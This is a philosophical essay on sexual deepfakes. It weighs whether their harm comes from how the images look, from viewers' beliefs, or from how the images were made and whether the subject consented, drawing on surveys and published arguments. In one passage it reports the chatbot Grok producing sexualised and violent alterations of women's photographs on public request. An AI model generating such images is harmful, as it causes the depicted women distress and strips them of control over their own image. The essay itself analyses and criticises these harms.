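The viewers include the woman herself, since much of the harm begins when she sees the picture. If the argument is right, the secret photograph, the edited photograph, the image made from her name, the chance lookalike and the painting should all harm her about equally. The unrecognisable image and the image of no one shouldn't harm her at all. The cartoon is harder to classify because it looks like her but not like a photograph.

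The second premise is too strong. Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a video's power as evidence comes partly from its source. People may doubt a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source they trust, so identical files can do different amounts of harm. What people believe about an image's history matters too. If the woman learns that someone hid a camera in her flat, she will be afraid to undress there, but she would be just as afraid if she mistook the lookalike for a secret photograph.

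A defender of the argument can therefore fall back on the weaker claim that two images do her the same harm if they look alike and people believe the same things about them. An image's real origin would then affect the harm only by affecting what people believe.

### What the picture does to her

After a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, strangers sent her messages asking what she charged for sex. She went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and afterwards she censored her own work. Some of the strangers may have believed the video and others may have just enjoyed using it against her, but she received the messages in either case.

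De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, looks for a wrong that doesn't depend on damage to reputation. She thinks a pornographic deepfake would wrong the person in it even if that person were the only one who saw it. On her account, the distinctive wrong is using digital data that represent someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would object to. She thinks that whether the deepfake deceives viewers and what its maker intended also affect how bad it is.

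Part of her reasoning comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. But Kant identified a person mainly with their will, and de Ruiter thinks this can't explain why it is so disturbing to see your own face in such a scene. To explain that, she turns to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies, rather than merely having them. Others know us by our faces and voices, so it is hard to disown a realistic picture of your own face.

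De Ruiter supports this with a journalist's 2019 interviews with women whose faces appeared in deepfake pornography. One, Amy, worried that people might believe the video. Another, Tina, said it felt "weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be". Tina's complaint would make sense even if nobody believed the video.

De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. It forbids others to manipulate data representing their face or voice into "hyper-realistic" footage they would object to, though it doesn't give them full control over how others show them. This seems too broad, because it would apparently have forbidden Jordan Peele's deepfake of Barack Obama, made to warn about deepfakes, if Obama had objected. De Ruiter leaves the exact scope of the right to later work.

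De Ruiter's account also depends only partly on appearance. The cartoon uses the woman's photograph but seems to fall outside the rule because it isn't hyper-realistic. The lookalike is realistic enough but seems to fall outside it too, because the man who generated it used no data about her. De Ruiter compares deepfakes with revenge pornography, in which someone shares real sexual pictures without consent. She expects both to cause similar distress, humiliation and damage to reputation. But she thinks the wrong is different, because the victim of revenge pornography didn't agree to the sharing, while the victim of a deepfake didn't agree to the use of her face. So appearance may not explain the wrong, even if it explains the harm.

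Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three further harms, one of which they call virtual domination. On an early Reddit forum, users ordered videos of particular actresses performing particular acts, and some wanted videos of former girlfriends. Since these users cared so much about which woman they saw, Rini and Cohen think part of the appeal was power over her. The woman on the screen does whatever the user asked. Realism presumably adds to the appeal, but an artist who drew recognisable women to order would be selling something similar.

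Another is illocutionary harm, which someone suffers when others unfairly force her to say something. In a political legend, Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but wants to make his opponent deny it. Rini and Cohen think the opponent is harmed even if everyone accepts his denial.

The same harm can occur when what the fake shows is true. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She didn't want to deny that she was a lesbian, but she wasn't ready to talk about it, and for years she avoided the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian. Respectable papers would have treated this as news unless she denied it, so she would have had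 to lie or come out.

The woman in the flat faces something similar, but her possible answers depend on which of the two matching pictures her mother asks about. She can truthfully say that the lookalike isn't her, though she would rather not have the conversation. If the question is about the secret photograph, she has to lie, refuse to answer or admit that it shows her. This is a problem even for the weaker version of the argument, because she can honestly deny only one of the pictures even though her mother may believe the same things about both.

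The defender could reply that the woman's own beliefs differ, since she knows which picture is real. That saves the argument, but it also shows how much the argument now depends on beliefs about the pictures' origin.

Rini and Cohen's most speculative worry is about memory. They describe experiments in which people saw doctored photographs of themselves with broken pencils or unsealed envelopes, and were then more likely to remember breaking the pencils or leaving the envelopes unsealed. In another experiment, researchers showed people doctored footage in which they seemed to cheat at gambling. Afterwards these people were prepared to confess in writing to something they hadn't done, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine someone using a long series of slightly altered videos to make a victim distrust her memory altogether, which they call panoptic gaslighting.

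A single picture could have a little of this effect on the woman in the flat. Nobody remembers every time they undressed, so when she first sees the lookalike, she can't be sure that nobody filmed her. She may well take the smoke alarm apart to look for a lens, which she wouldn't do after seeing the cartoon.

Harris is more interested in viewers who aren't fooled. Someone who knows that a picture is fake may still think of it whenever he meets the woman it shows. Harris says that viewers can form such associations without any false belief, and that the associations can harm the people shown. He mentions an obviously edited video of Joe Biden that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 election, which could damage Biden's image without deceiving anyone. The philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" may describe such reactions, which are automatic and don't change in response to reasons. The reactions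 of the viewers Clark and Lewandowsky warned are consistent with this account, though some of those viewers may have believed the confession.

Other philosophers say the harm is to a person's social identity, meaning who she is in the eyes of the people around her. A teacher lets her pupils know her in one way and her husband in another, and much of her control over her own life comes from keeping these relationships distinct. On this view, people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, and spreading a deliberately false sexual depiction of someone violates that right. A made-up story could violate it too, but a realistic video is more serious because it is harder to doubt. A harmless joke, such as a video that puts Jim Carrey's face on Spider-Man, doesn't violate it because it doesn't change how anyone relates to Carrey.

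Tampering has to be intentional, so the man who generated the lookalike by accident hasn't violated this right. The account also doesn't explain what is wrong with the secret photograph, which isn't false. So two pictures that look the same and change the woman's life in the same way can be wrong for different reasons.

### Would a label remove the harm?

An honest label would prevent any harm that comes only from false belief. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults how wrong they thought various deepfakes were. Labelling a video as fictional made non-pornographic deepfakes seem substantially less wrong, but not pornographic ones. The result suggests that people object to a fake video of someone taking drugs largely because others might believe it, and to fake pornography for other reasons as well. However, the participants were judging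 other people's cases, so the study doesn't measure how a label affects a victim.

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States to imagine deepfakes of themselves. The participants objected mostly to sexual content, and even more to sharing it than to creating it. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for it. The stronger objection to sharing fits the first premise, since sharing adds viewers, but the objection to creation suggests that the harm doesn't depend only on viewers.

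*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. Eight per cent said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way without their permission. The survey also covered secret filming, stolen pictures, threats and sharing. Of those who had experienced any of these abuses, including digital alteration, 61.4% reported at least one harm and 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. These figures combine real and altered images, so they can't show whether the two do equal harm.

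A few people said they had suffered no harm because nobody else had seen the pictures, as the first premise would predict. One man in Mexico lost a relationship because someone implied that a photo of him was recent. The harm came from a false belief about when the photo was taken, which nobody could correct by looking at the photo.

Men reported altered sexual images more often than women did (9.4% against 6.6%). But across all the kinds of abuse in the survey, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health. Men more often said they were fine with what happened, or found it funny or flattering. The comparison is imperfect because men and women may have experienced different kinds of abuse. Still, it suggests similar pictures harm women more, because of how other people treat women who appear in them.

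The survey also asked how far various acts deserved to be crimes, on a scale from −2 to 2. Sharing real sexual pictures without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing pornographic deepfakes of ordinary people. Filming or photographing someone without consent scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. The smaller gap for sharing makes sense if appearance causes most of the harm once a picture circulates, because a real picture and a fake one can then do much the same damage. When the pictures are being made, only filming involves spying on someone.

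In Kugler and Pace's American research, people judged pornographic deepfakes about as harmful as real sexual pictures shared without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This also supports the claim that the two kinds of image do similar harm, though it is again evidence of people's opinions rather than of the harm itself.

Newer research looks more closely at cases where viewers know a picture is fake. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) draws on interviews with 15 women, whose main fear was that deepfakes would spread quickly and that people would treat them as evidence. But the women also said that people in their society blame and shun women over such content, even when those people know it is fake. Fifteen interviews can't show how often this happens, but they describe how a picture can damage a woman's standing without fooling anyone.

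A much larger example occurred on X, the social media site, where users could ask the chatbot Grok to alter other people's photographs. They often asked in public, so anyone who read the thread could see that the result was fake, and a label would have added little. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found requests for sexualised images in 1,526 of 50,041 conversations. In *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, Fisher (2026) writes that many women suffered severe distress when Grok showed them in bikinis, in sexual positions or covered in blood and bruises.

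Some people who make deepfakes of celebrities voluntarily label them as fake, so deception can't be what attracts them. In a discussion recorded by The Open University, Lisa Lazard says that fan communities usually post notices that their pictures are fake and describe them as a kind of imaginative play.

Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the central harm of deepfake pornography is the making and circulating of sexual pictures without consent, and not mainly the deception of viewers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that identifying intimate content as AI-generated doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. The evidence supports both claims, although much of it concerns what people think about the harm. Appearance can still matter, because a labelled picture looks exactly like the person it shows.

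Some victims feel that others have "seen them naked". Koplin and Bhatia (2026) note this in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, but reply that an invented body can't reveal anything private about the real one. They also worry that calling deepfakes privacy violations makes things worse, because it encourages the fantasy that deepfake apps really show what a person looks like undressed.

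They are right about that, but if a woman feels exposed by a picture of her face on somebody else's body, she is distressed by what the picture seems to show, since it doesn't show her own body. This is some of the best evidence for the appearance view. Koplin and Bhatia themselves say that a vivid picture can distort how someone sees you more than a private fantasy would.

### How much does realism matter?

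The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* compares a sexual deepfake of a woman with a nude painting of her, both made without her consent. Both can circulate, but the deepfake seems worse. The proposed explanation is that viewers are much more likely to believe the deepfake. Even if they don't, it may bias them against her.

That is an appeal to intuition, and there is little direct evidence. Kugler and Pace found that people considered a defamatory deepfake more harmful than a defamatory written story. But a video differs from a story in many ways besides realism. People may also overestimate the difference in harm, since *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* found that homemade deepfakes about political scandals weren't consistently more damaging than text. Kate, one of the women in de Ruiter's article, said that a still picture made in Photoshop can look obviously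 fake, whereas seeing her own face move and react made her panic. Her experience suggests that realism makes the harm worse, but she was comparing her video with an imagined picture.

A better test would show people the same person in the same scene, once as a photorealistic picture and once as a cartoon, both clearly labeled. It would be unethical to try this with real victims and their employers. But researchers could ask people to imagine pictures of themselves, as Brigham and colleagues did, and vary how realistic the pictures were.

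Until someone runs such a test, we have to rely on examples. Suppose a pupil uses software to turn a teacher's photograph into a nude cartoon and sends it to the whole school. No one thinks she posed for it, but she still has to teach a class that has seen it, and any laugh may be about the picture. It would be very odd to say that the cartoon did her no harm. A picture that looked like a photograph would probably be worse, because some parents would believe it was real and she might lose her job.

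An image can also be realistic without being high quality. People who secretly film others often use bad cameras in poor light, so a dark, grainy fake may be more convincing than a sharp one.

### Why not just shrug?

Anyone can now make a realistic sexual picture of anyone else, and some people think we should respond with indifference. A nude picture used to be a sign that the person had undressed in front of a camera. Now it may only mean that someone with a phone has a grudge against them. Those who favor indifference argue that once everyone understands this, such pictures will no longer shock people, and a woman will have no more reason to be ashamed of one than of a rude drawing on a toilet wall. Indifference would even protect a woman who really was photographed in secret, since people would assume the picture was fake.

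This may be right about harms that depend on belief, because an employer who understands how easy these pictures are to make has less reason to dismiss her. It is much less convincing about harms that don't. People who saw the pictures from Grok could know how they were made, and the women were still distressed. The Bangladeshi women expected blame for pictures that everyone knew were fake. The associations Harris describes don't depend on belief either, so knowing more about the technology may not prevent them.

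Few people accept the argument so far. Respondents in the ten-country survey rated how far they agreed that nobody should get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake pornography, without their permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country. But most respondents in 2023 knew little or nothing about deepfake pornography, and their views may change as it becomes familiar. The low scores also don't show that it would be bad if people stopped getting upset about such videos.

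A more serious problem, Fisher argues, is that publicly bombarding women with such images gives other people control over how these women present themselves online. A woman who knows that strangers will digitally undress her in any photograph she posts may stop posting them. That is a loss even if everyone knows the images are fake. Telling her to ignore the images still leaves her to choose between putting up with them and not posting photographs.

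It also matters who is dismissing the harm, because "it's only a fake" is easier to say about a picture of somebody else. *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes interviews by Monash University researchers with people who had made or shared such pictures. Many understood that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but when discussing their own, they blamed the victim, denied what they had done or called it a joke. None of them had faced legal consequences.

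The argument is more persuasive as advice to the audience. People shouldn't dismiss, divorce or avoid a woman over a picture they know is fake, and she would suffer much less if they stopped. The men in the ten-country survey who found the whole thing funny may have been able to do so partly because their friends did too. But better behaviour from the audience wouldn't excuse the person who made the picture. The Prindle Institute's essay argues that he treats her as an object for other people's gratification and ignores her say over her own body, even if she suffers no material loss. Kirkpatrick likewise complains that accounts based on harm miss wrongs that cause no harm.

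Assuming that every sexual picture is fake would also harm people. A woman who had really been filmed would find it easier to keep her job, but harder to persuade the police to look for a camera.

### Looking like a photograph and looking like her

The harms discussed so far depend on different features of a picture. Some entries in this table are judgements, because researchers have done little testing with cartoons.

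| How the picture harms her | Must it pass for a photograph? | Must someone recognise her? | Would an honest label prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers wrongly believe she undressed for a camera | Usually | Yes | Largely, if they trust the label |
| She has to deny it | No, though it adds pressure | Yes | Not always |
| She doubts her memory or fears a hidden camera | Yes | She must recognise herself | Yes, if she trusts the label |
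| Viewers associate her with the scene | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| People mock or blame her anyway | No | Yes | No |
| She feels exposed or degraded | Unclear | She must recognise herself | Often not |

Looking like a photograph matters most when the harm depends on people believing the image is real. The evidence about labels is therefore evidence against the idea that photographic realism causes all the harm, but it has almost no bearing on the role of recognisability. The women shown undressed in Grok's images were still recognisable, and so were the celebrities whose fans posted notices. If most of the harm to the person shown depends on how the image looks, the important part of its appearance is probably that people can tell who she is.

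Even that may overstate how much the picture's appearance matters. According to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), people often post these pictures with information that identifies the victim, and victims face harassment and stalking as a result. A stalker who has a victim's name and address doesn't need a good likeness. Someone could also caption a generated image of a nonexistent person with a private woman's name and employer. Her friends would see at once that it wasn't her, but a customer who had never met her wouldn't, and she could lose her job.

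## The case for causal origin: consent and authority over one's image

A synthetic image can harm the person it shows only if someone other than its maker sees it, even if that is only the person herself. For example, a woman can lose her job over a false caption on a picture that looks nothing like her, but only if a customer or an employer sees it. To test whether a synthetic image can wrong someone without harming her, philosophers imagine one that nobody sees except the man who made it.

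### A deepfake that nobody else can see

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman, and Kirkpatrick retells it. A woman posts pictures and videos of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that he can't pass the file on and that neither she nor anyone else will ever find out about it. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man has done something wrong.

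Most people also see nothing wrong with an ordinary sexual fantasy, though nobody asks permission for one. Malbas (2019), in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, interviewed Öhman about why this is hard to reconcile with objecting to deepfakes. Both are images someone builds from publicly available information, often with about the same effort, and Öhman doubts that it matters in itself that the deepfake is a file. If nothing important separates them, we have to excuse the deepfake or condemn the fantasy, and neither seems right.

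Öhman's solution is to consider harm to the group as well as the individual. A hate crime harms both its victim and the group the victim belongs to, and Öhman thinks some acts harm only one of them. The secret deepfake may not harm the woman in it. But men make most deepfake pornography, for men, from pictures of women who never agreed, and he holds that the practice as a whole threatens women as a group. Sexual fantasy isn't gendered in this way, even if some fantasies are objectionable. Mahr likewise treats sexual deepfakes as a continuation of gendered power.

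This may well be true of the practice, but it doesn't give the woman in the picture a complaint of her own. Benn makes this objection to all arguments about what pornography does to women in general. Kirkpatrick suggests imagining a deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual man instead. Most people would probably say it wrongs him too, though men like him aren't an oppressed group.

*Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that the part deepfakes play in oppression depends on how people share them and use them as weapons. If so, a deepfake that nobody can share is a poor example of the problem. The blogger also doubts that Öhman can excuse a man who draws pornographic pictures of women he has met. Öhman says that drawing isn't a common means of oppressing women, but his argument resembles an older feminist case against all pornography,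 which could easily cover drawings.

Benn and Kirkpatrick both argue that the person shown in a synthetic image has their own grounds for complaint, based at least partly on how the image was made.

### Two ways an image can be of you

Benn starts with ordinary pornographic photographs, which need separate consent even if the sex was consensual. She then asks why a fake made from an innocent photograph should need consent too.

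A sexual deepfake may misrepresent you, but defamation doesn't explain what is wrong with it, because it can be objectionable even if it shows you having the kind of sex that nobody around you thinks shameful. If the original photograph was public, privacy doesn't explain the wrong either, because nobody has intruded on your private life, even though the deepfake seems to expose it. Benn adds that losing privacy wrongs us only when we haven't agreed to it, so she thinks the complaint about privacy is really about consent.

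Benn thinks an image can be of you in two ways. It can look like you, or it can have what she calls a material connection to you, as a photograph does because you were in front of the camera. To argue that this connection matters, she cites the critic Susan Sontag, who thought people would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another glorious portrait by Holbein. The son who saves the blurred snapshot of his mother from the fire has the same preference.

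Benn argues that a likeness may not be enough to make an image a picture of someone without a causal connection to that person, as when an ant crawling in sand happens to trace Churchill's likeness. If one identical twin makes pornography and her sister objects, Benn sees merit in both sisters' positions.

An image's causal connection to a person can matter even when the image doesn't look like them. Suppose someone photographs you naked from the neck down, or in silhouette, or so badly that the picture is a blur. You might not recognise yourself, but it is still a photograph of you, and Benn thinks anyone who uses it as pornography needs your consent.

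Two counterexamples suggest that this is too broad. First, a photographer causes a picture as much as the person in it does, but nobody would call it a picture of the photographer. Second, suppose you have sex in the alley behind Benn's house and leave a swirled handprint in the wet paint on her fence. If she then uses the print in a pornographic image, she doesn't seem to need your permission.

Benn doesn't expect everyone to agree about these cases. She thinks that when an image is connected to you, your claim over it is stronger the more it resembles you. She also points out that you might be horrified if a racist terrorist group adopted your handprint as its symbol. But you might be just as horrified to learn that the terrorists loved your novel, and you couldn't forbid them to read it. She then confines the argument to what a photograph captures. This excludes the photographer, who is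 behind the camera, but it is less clear why a print of your hand should count for less than a blurred photograph of it.

### Does the connection survive editing?

The connection must also hold when someone alters the photograph. Benn notes that photographers have always altered their pictures. By the 1850s they were combining negatives, because an exposure long enough for the subject left the sky too bright. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Now a phone can apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Someone making a pornographic photograph of you still needs your consent if they use a filter.

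This shows that editing doesn't remove a need for consent. But the deepfake started from a photograph that wasn't sexual, so Benn also has to show that editing can create one. She borrows a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea. Roughly, a picture is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. The same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler* but wasn't in *Life*. Benn argues that adding sexual content to a photograph of you changes its expected use just as publishing it in *Hustler* would, and that anyone who turns your image into pornography needs your consent.

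The argument also applies when someone posts your beach photograph, unaltered, on a pornographic website. People will now use the picture differently, but it looks the same and has the same causal link to you, so neither its appearance nor its causal origin can explain your new complaint.

A website's terms may give the company wide rights over the photographs you upload, but Benn replies that few people understand such terms or can practically refuse them. She also doubts that a general permission to use your pictures could cover pornography, because sexual consent has special limits. If you are unconscious, someone you have chosen can agree to surgery on your behalf, but not to sex or to pornography of you.

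Benn accepts that enough changes to a picture can break its causal connection to a person, as in her single-pixel case. There may be no definite point at which this happens, since a generated image can depend on someone's nose without depending on their skin.

Benn's view therefore considers more than an image's origin. On her view, someone whose photograph was used to make an image has a stronger claim if the image resembles them. She also says her argument can explain objections to wholly synthetic pornography whose maker intends people to recognise a particular person. But in a note she leaves open whether intending to show someone is enough if no photograph of them was used.

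### A face as raw material

Kirkpatrick gives origin a larger role. He starts from the philosopher David Owens's idea that, besides an interest in what happens to us, we have an "authority interest" in controlling what others may do. Suppose someone promises not to photograph you, then secretly does it anyway, and nobody else ever finds out. You are no worse off, but she has ignored your authority to decide whether to release her from the promise.

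Kirkpatrick argues that we have an interest in having authority over our own faces and voices, because they are how we act in public and how others know what we have done. Software can now use a person's face and voice to generate new performances. Someone who does this without her permission makes her appear to do something she didn't decide to do. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription" and thinks it wrongs her even if it does no harm.

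The copied pornographic scene is meant to isolate this wrong. Because the copy is accurate and the original is already public, it is hard to object to the copy on grounds of reputation, privacy or control over information. The actor might complain about lost earnings, but not if the original is free to watch. It still seems reasonable for the actor to say, "I agreed to that performance and not to this one." Kirkpatrick compares the maker of the copy to a man who forges your cheque to pay himself what you owe him.

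Kirkpatrick adds that the forger wrongs you even if he dies before he can cash the cheque. But by then he has also stolen your chequebook and tried to take your money. A bored friend who copies your signature on a notepad and throws the page away hardly wrongs you at all. The copied scene is like the cheque, because its maker releases it to the public as the actor's performance. Öhman's secret deepfake is more like the signature on the notepad, since nobody will ever take it for something the woman did. So the comparison supports Kirkpatrick's verdict on the copied scene better than his verdict on the secret deepfake.

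If every unauthorised use of someone's image wronged them, a great deal of ordinary life would be wrong. Kirkpatrick considers four cases that seem innocent:

- Someone shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph to explain the haircut they want.
- A hobbyist paints a realistic portrait in oils from a celebrity's public photograph.
- An animator draws a crude and embarrassing caricature of a politician.
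- Someone uses a yearbook photograph as the start of a private sexual fantasy.

Kirkpatrick says that the painter and the animator depict their subjects. They look at someone and interpret what they see, so the picture comes from their own skill and work. He treats the haircut the same way, as a use of someone's appearance for reference. A deepfake instead simulates its subject, because software processes her face to produce a performance. He considers the fantasy innocent for a different reason. Authority interests, he thinks, concern acts that shared rules can govern, and a private thought isn't one. A deepfake exists outside its maker's head, even if he never shows it to anyone.

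Permission matters a great deal on this view. A film studio may make an actor look younger if the actor agrees, and someone who is losing the ability to speak may have software recreate their voice. A warning label doesn't remove the basic wrong, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. Kirkpatrick extends the account to hidden cameras, where the victim loses the authority to decide who sees her body.

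Neither author discusses the test images, but the two arguments seem to imply these results for the seven that involve the woman in the flat. As before, all seven show her undressing.

| Test image | Does it need her consent, as an image of her by likeness or connection? | Does it usurp her authority over her image? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret photograph | Yes | Yes, over who sees her body |
| Edited photograph | Yes | Yes |
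| Image made from a name alone | Yes, if the link through the training data is strong enough | Probably, if the model has learned her face |
| Chance lookalike | Probably not | No |
| Photorealistic painting by hand | Probably, since the painter used her photographs | Apparently not |
| Recognisable cartoon made from a photograph | Yes | Unclear: software processed her face, but a cartoon hardly simulates her |
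| Unrecognisable image made from someone's photograph | Yes, unless the changes broke the chain, but her claim is weaker | Unclear: software used her face, but nobody would think the act was hers |

Both arguments differ most from the case for appearance over the chance lookalike. It could do her as much damage as the edited photograph, but making it does not seem to wrong her on either argument. The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the painting.

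### The same picture painted by hand

Suppose two men download the same twenty public photographs of an actress. One gives them to an app and soon has a picture of her undressing. The other spends three months painting the same scene from the photographs, then keeps a photo of the canvas on his phone. The two pictures are equally lifelike, and only their makers will ever see them. If Kirkpatrick is right, the man with the app has wronged her, but the painter apparently hasn't.

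Kirkpatrick's example of the hobbyist doesn't support this verdict, because nothing suggests that the oil portrait is sexual. Comparing it with a pornographic deepfake changes both the tool and the subject. Someone who asks an app for an ordinary portrait of the actress seems about as innocent as the hobbyist, while the painter's picture of her undressing seems much more objectionable than the hobbyist's portrait. This suggests that the subject matters more than the tool.

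Kirkpatrick treats the painter differently because the painting comes from the painter's own skill and perception. But forging a signature also takes skill and perception. The man with the stolen chequebook studied your handwriting and carefully copied it with a pen, and that doesn't excuse him.

Kirkpatrick also says that a painting doesn't purport to be something its subject did. That is much less true of a picture that passes for a photograph on a phone than of a framed canvas. He can't reply that a deepfake is more likely to fool people, since he holds that the wrong doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

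The best defence of the distinction comes from the trace view of photographs. The app's picture is a trace of the actress and the painting isn't, so the app's picture may have more of the sense of nearness that Benn describes. This difference is real, but the actress doesn't seem likely to care about it. The trace is of her face, which she had already made public, and the app invented the body. If she found out about both men, she would be unlikely to forgive the painter just because his picture of her face depended on his beliefs about how it looks.

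Few people can paint like this, while anyone can use the app a hundred times in an afternoon. That is a good reason for lawmakers to worry more about the app, but it doesn't show that the man who used it once did something worse than the painter.

A defender of causal origin would do better to drop the claim that the algorithm has a special role and say that both men wronged her. The Prindle Institute allows that a nude painting and an explicit deepfake may both violate the subject's consent. Benn's argument seems to cover the painter too, since the painter used the actress's likeness and her photographs to make a sexual picture. This position is harder to defend for satire, because artists have long drawn rude pictures of kings and presidents without asking. But a defender can reply that the value of satire sometimes outweighs the subject's claim, and that much satire isn't pornography on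 Rea's definition because it isn't meant to arouse anyone.

Suppose a painter sees a woman once in a café and later paints her from memory, without photographs. If his picture shows her undressing and looks just like her, she seems to have much the same complaint as if he had used photographs. The picture's origin still involves her, because he set out to make a sexual picture of her and used what he remembered of her appearance. A picture that resembled her only by chance would have no such history, even if it looked exactly the same.

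Kirkpatrick mentions a case that separates these features the other way. A program makes deepfakes from randomly chosen public photographs of women, and the man who runs it never learns who the women are. The program uses each woman's face, but the man isn't interested in any particular woman. He still does something objectionable, because he has decided to make sexual pictures of real people without asking them. But if the café painter's victim has the more personal complaint, it is because the painter chose her.

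### A name and nothing else

An image made from a name alone is a problem for the view that the wrong lies in using a person's data. A man who types a film star's name into a generator never handles her photographs. A company collected them years ago, along with millions of others, and he may not know how the model learned her face.

The natural reply is that the user can use the film star's face without having extracted it himself. If somebody carves a rubber stamp of your signature and sells it, a customer who stamps a cheque with it still signs in your name. Similarly, the company may have wronged the film star by training on her photographs, and the user may wrong her again by using the model to produce her face. Benn says her argument can explain why people object to identifiable pornographic images from such models.

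The reply works only if the model has learned the person's face. Prompting it with a private woman's name will probably produce a stranger's face, so the image doesn't use hers. She might still resent the attempt, but then her complaint is about what the man was trying to do.

A more persistent man could still get a likeness of her by generating pictures of invented women until one happened to look like her, as in the earlier case of the absent colleague. The software would never have processed her face, so by Kirkpatrick's test he would apparently have conscripted nothing. Yet he wanted a sexual picture of her and got one, just like a man who uploads her photograph. It would be very strange if he could avoid wronging her by using a slower method.

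Benn's account can cover this case if intending to show someone is enough to require their consent. She left that question open, partly because she thought wholly synthetic pictures of real people were rare. People can now make them by typing a name, so the question needs an answer, and the example of the persistent man suggests that the intention is enough.

Relying on training data alone leads to the opposite problem. Benn notes that if the causal chain from a person to an image never breaks, everyone whose photographs helped train a model could object whenever someone used it to make pornography. Millions of people would then have a say over a picture that looked like none of them. To avoid this, Benn could also require that the picture resemble the person or that its maker intended to depict them. The training data would still help explain why the film star's face appeared, but they wouldn't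 be enough to give the star grounds for complaint.

### Party hats and apples

Taken literally, the right against algorithmic conscription makes it wrong for a father to open his daughter's eyes in a team photograph with an app that also redraws the face of the girl beside her. It also makes it wrong for a friend to add a party hat to a photo of you. In both cases, software uses someone's face as raw material without permission.

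Kirkpatrick could say that such edits are wrong but trivial, like cutting across the corner of a stranger's lawn. A better reply is that we already permit many of them without saying so. Friends who exchange photographs expect some silly edits, and parents expect the team photograph to be retouched so that everyone looks awake. Having authority over something includes being able to let people use it without asking each time. Benn doesn't need this reply, because on her view only some uses of a picture require consent. Besides pornography, she suggests that these include advertisements, fake political speeches and the use of someone's photograph to illustrate a news story about obesity.

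Both views still have to explain why sexual edits are so much worse than others. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that lack of consent alone can't explain this. In 2024 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her. If the makers had instead shown her eating an apple or playing the piano, they would still have lacked her consent, but few people would think they had done anything nearly as bad. The difference must therefore have something to do with sex.

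Räsänen thinks this creates a dilemma for people who accept online sex work, such as selling sexual videos on the subscription site OnlyFans. If sex is special, selling videos of it to strangers seems wrong. If it isn't, a sexual deepfake should be no worse than one with an apple. Appealing to reputation doesn't do much to resolve the dilemma, since a deepfake of someone who already sells sexual videos seems just as wrong as one of Meloni. The philosopher Fiona Woollard suggests that control over one's sexual life matters more than other kinds of control, but Räsänen objects that this makes sex special again.

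The dilemma depends on treating "special" as if it meant "private". A woman may publish her own diary for money, and nobody need think she has betrayed anything. If someone else publishes it without asking, he wrongs her seriously, and much more than if he had published her shopping list. A diary matters enough that she should decide who reads it, but that doesn't mean she ought to keep it secret. Sex can be special in the same sense. This view is close to Woollard's and doesn't condemn OnlyFans.

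But the answer limits what causal origin can explain. The apple deepfake and the sexual one may both be made without permission, from the same photograph and with the same software. The sexual one is much worse because of what it shows. So even if how a picture was made explains why its subject has a complaint, we have to look at the picture to know how serious the complaint is.

### Does a private image wrong anyone?

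Much of the case for a wrong without harm rests on the secret deepfake, and people disagree about whether making one is wrong. Kirkpatrick concedes an "intuition stalemate". Nearly everyone would condemn the rape of an unconscious person who never finds out and suffers no injury, but some people see a private deepfake as little more than a technologically aided fantasy. He therefore offers his account mainly to those who already think the deepfake is wrong. He also quotes the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who don't find it obvious that making deepfake pornography and keeping it strictly private is inherently wrong.

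Some of the discomfort with private deepfakes may come from the risk that they will leak, which we find hard to ignore even in a hypothetical case. Someone could steal the man's phone, for example. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions knows of no deepfake that is impossible to share, and might find private ones less troubling if they carried no risk. The risk is a good reason to object to actual private deepfakes, but it doesn't support the case for origin, because a painting or a chance lookalike could also leak and would do as much damage if people took it for a photograph.

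Kirkpatrick's distinction between a deepfake and a fantasy is also weaker than it looks. He says a deepfake is a stable object outside its maker's mind. But some people can't form mental pictures. Suppose one of them uses software that shows him a synthetic image of an actress undressing for ten seconds, then permanently erases it. His neighbour imagines the same scene. If only the first man has wronged her, the reason can't be that he made something lasting. Kirkpatrick could reply that the software worked on her photographs outside anyone's head, where shared rules can apply. That explains how there could be a rule against it, but not why there should be one.

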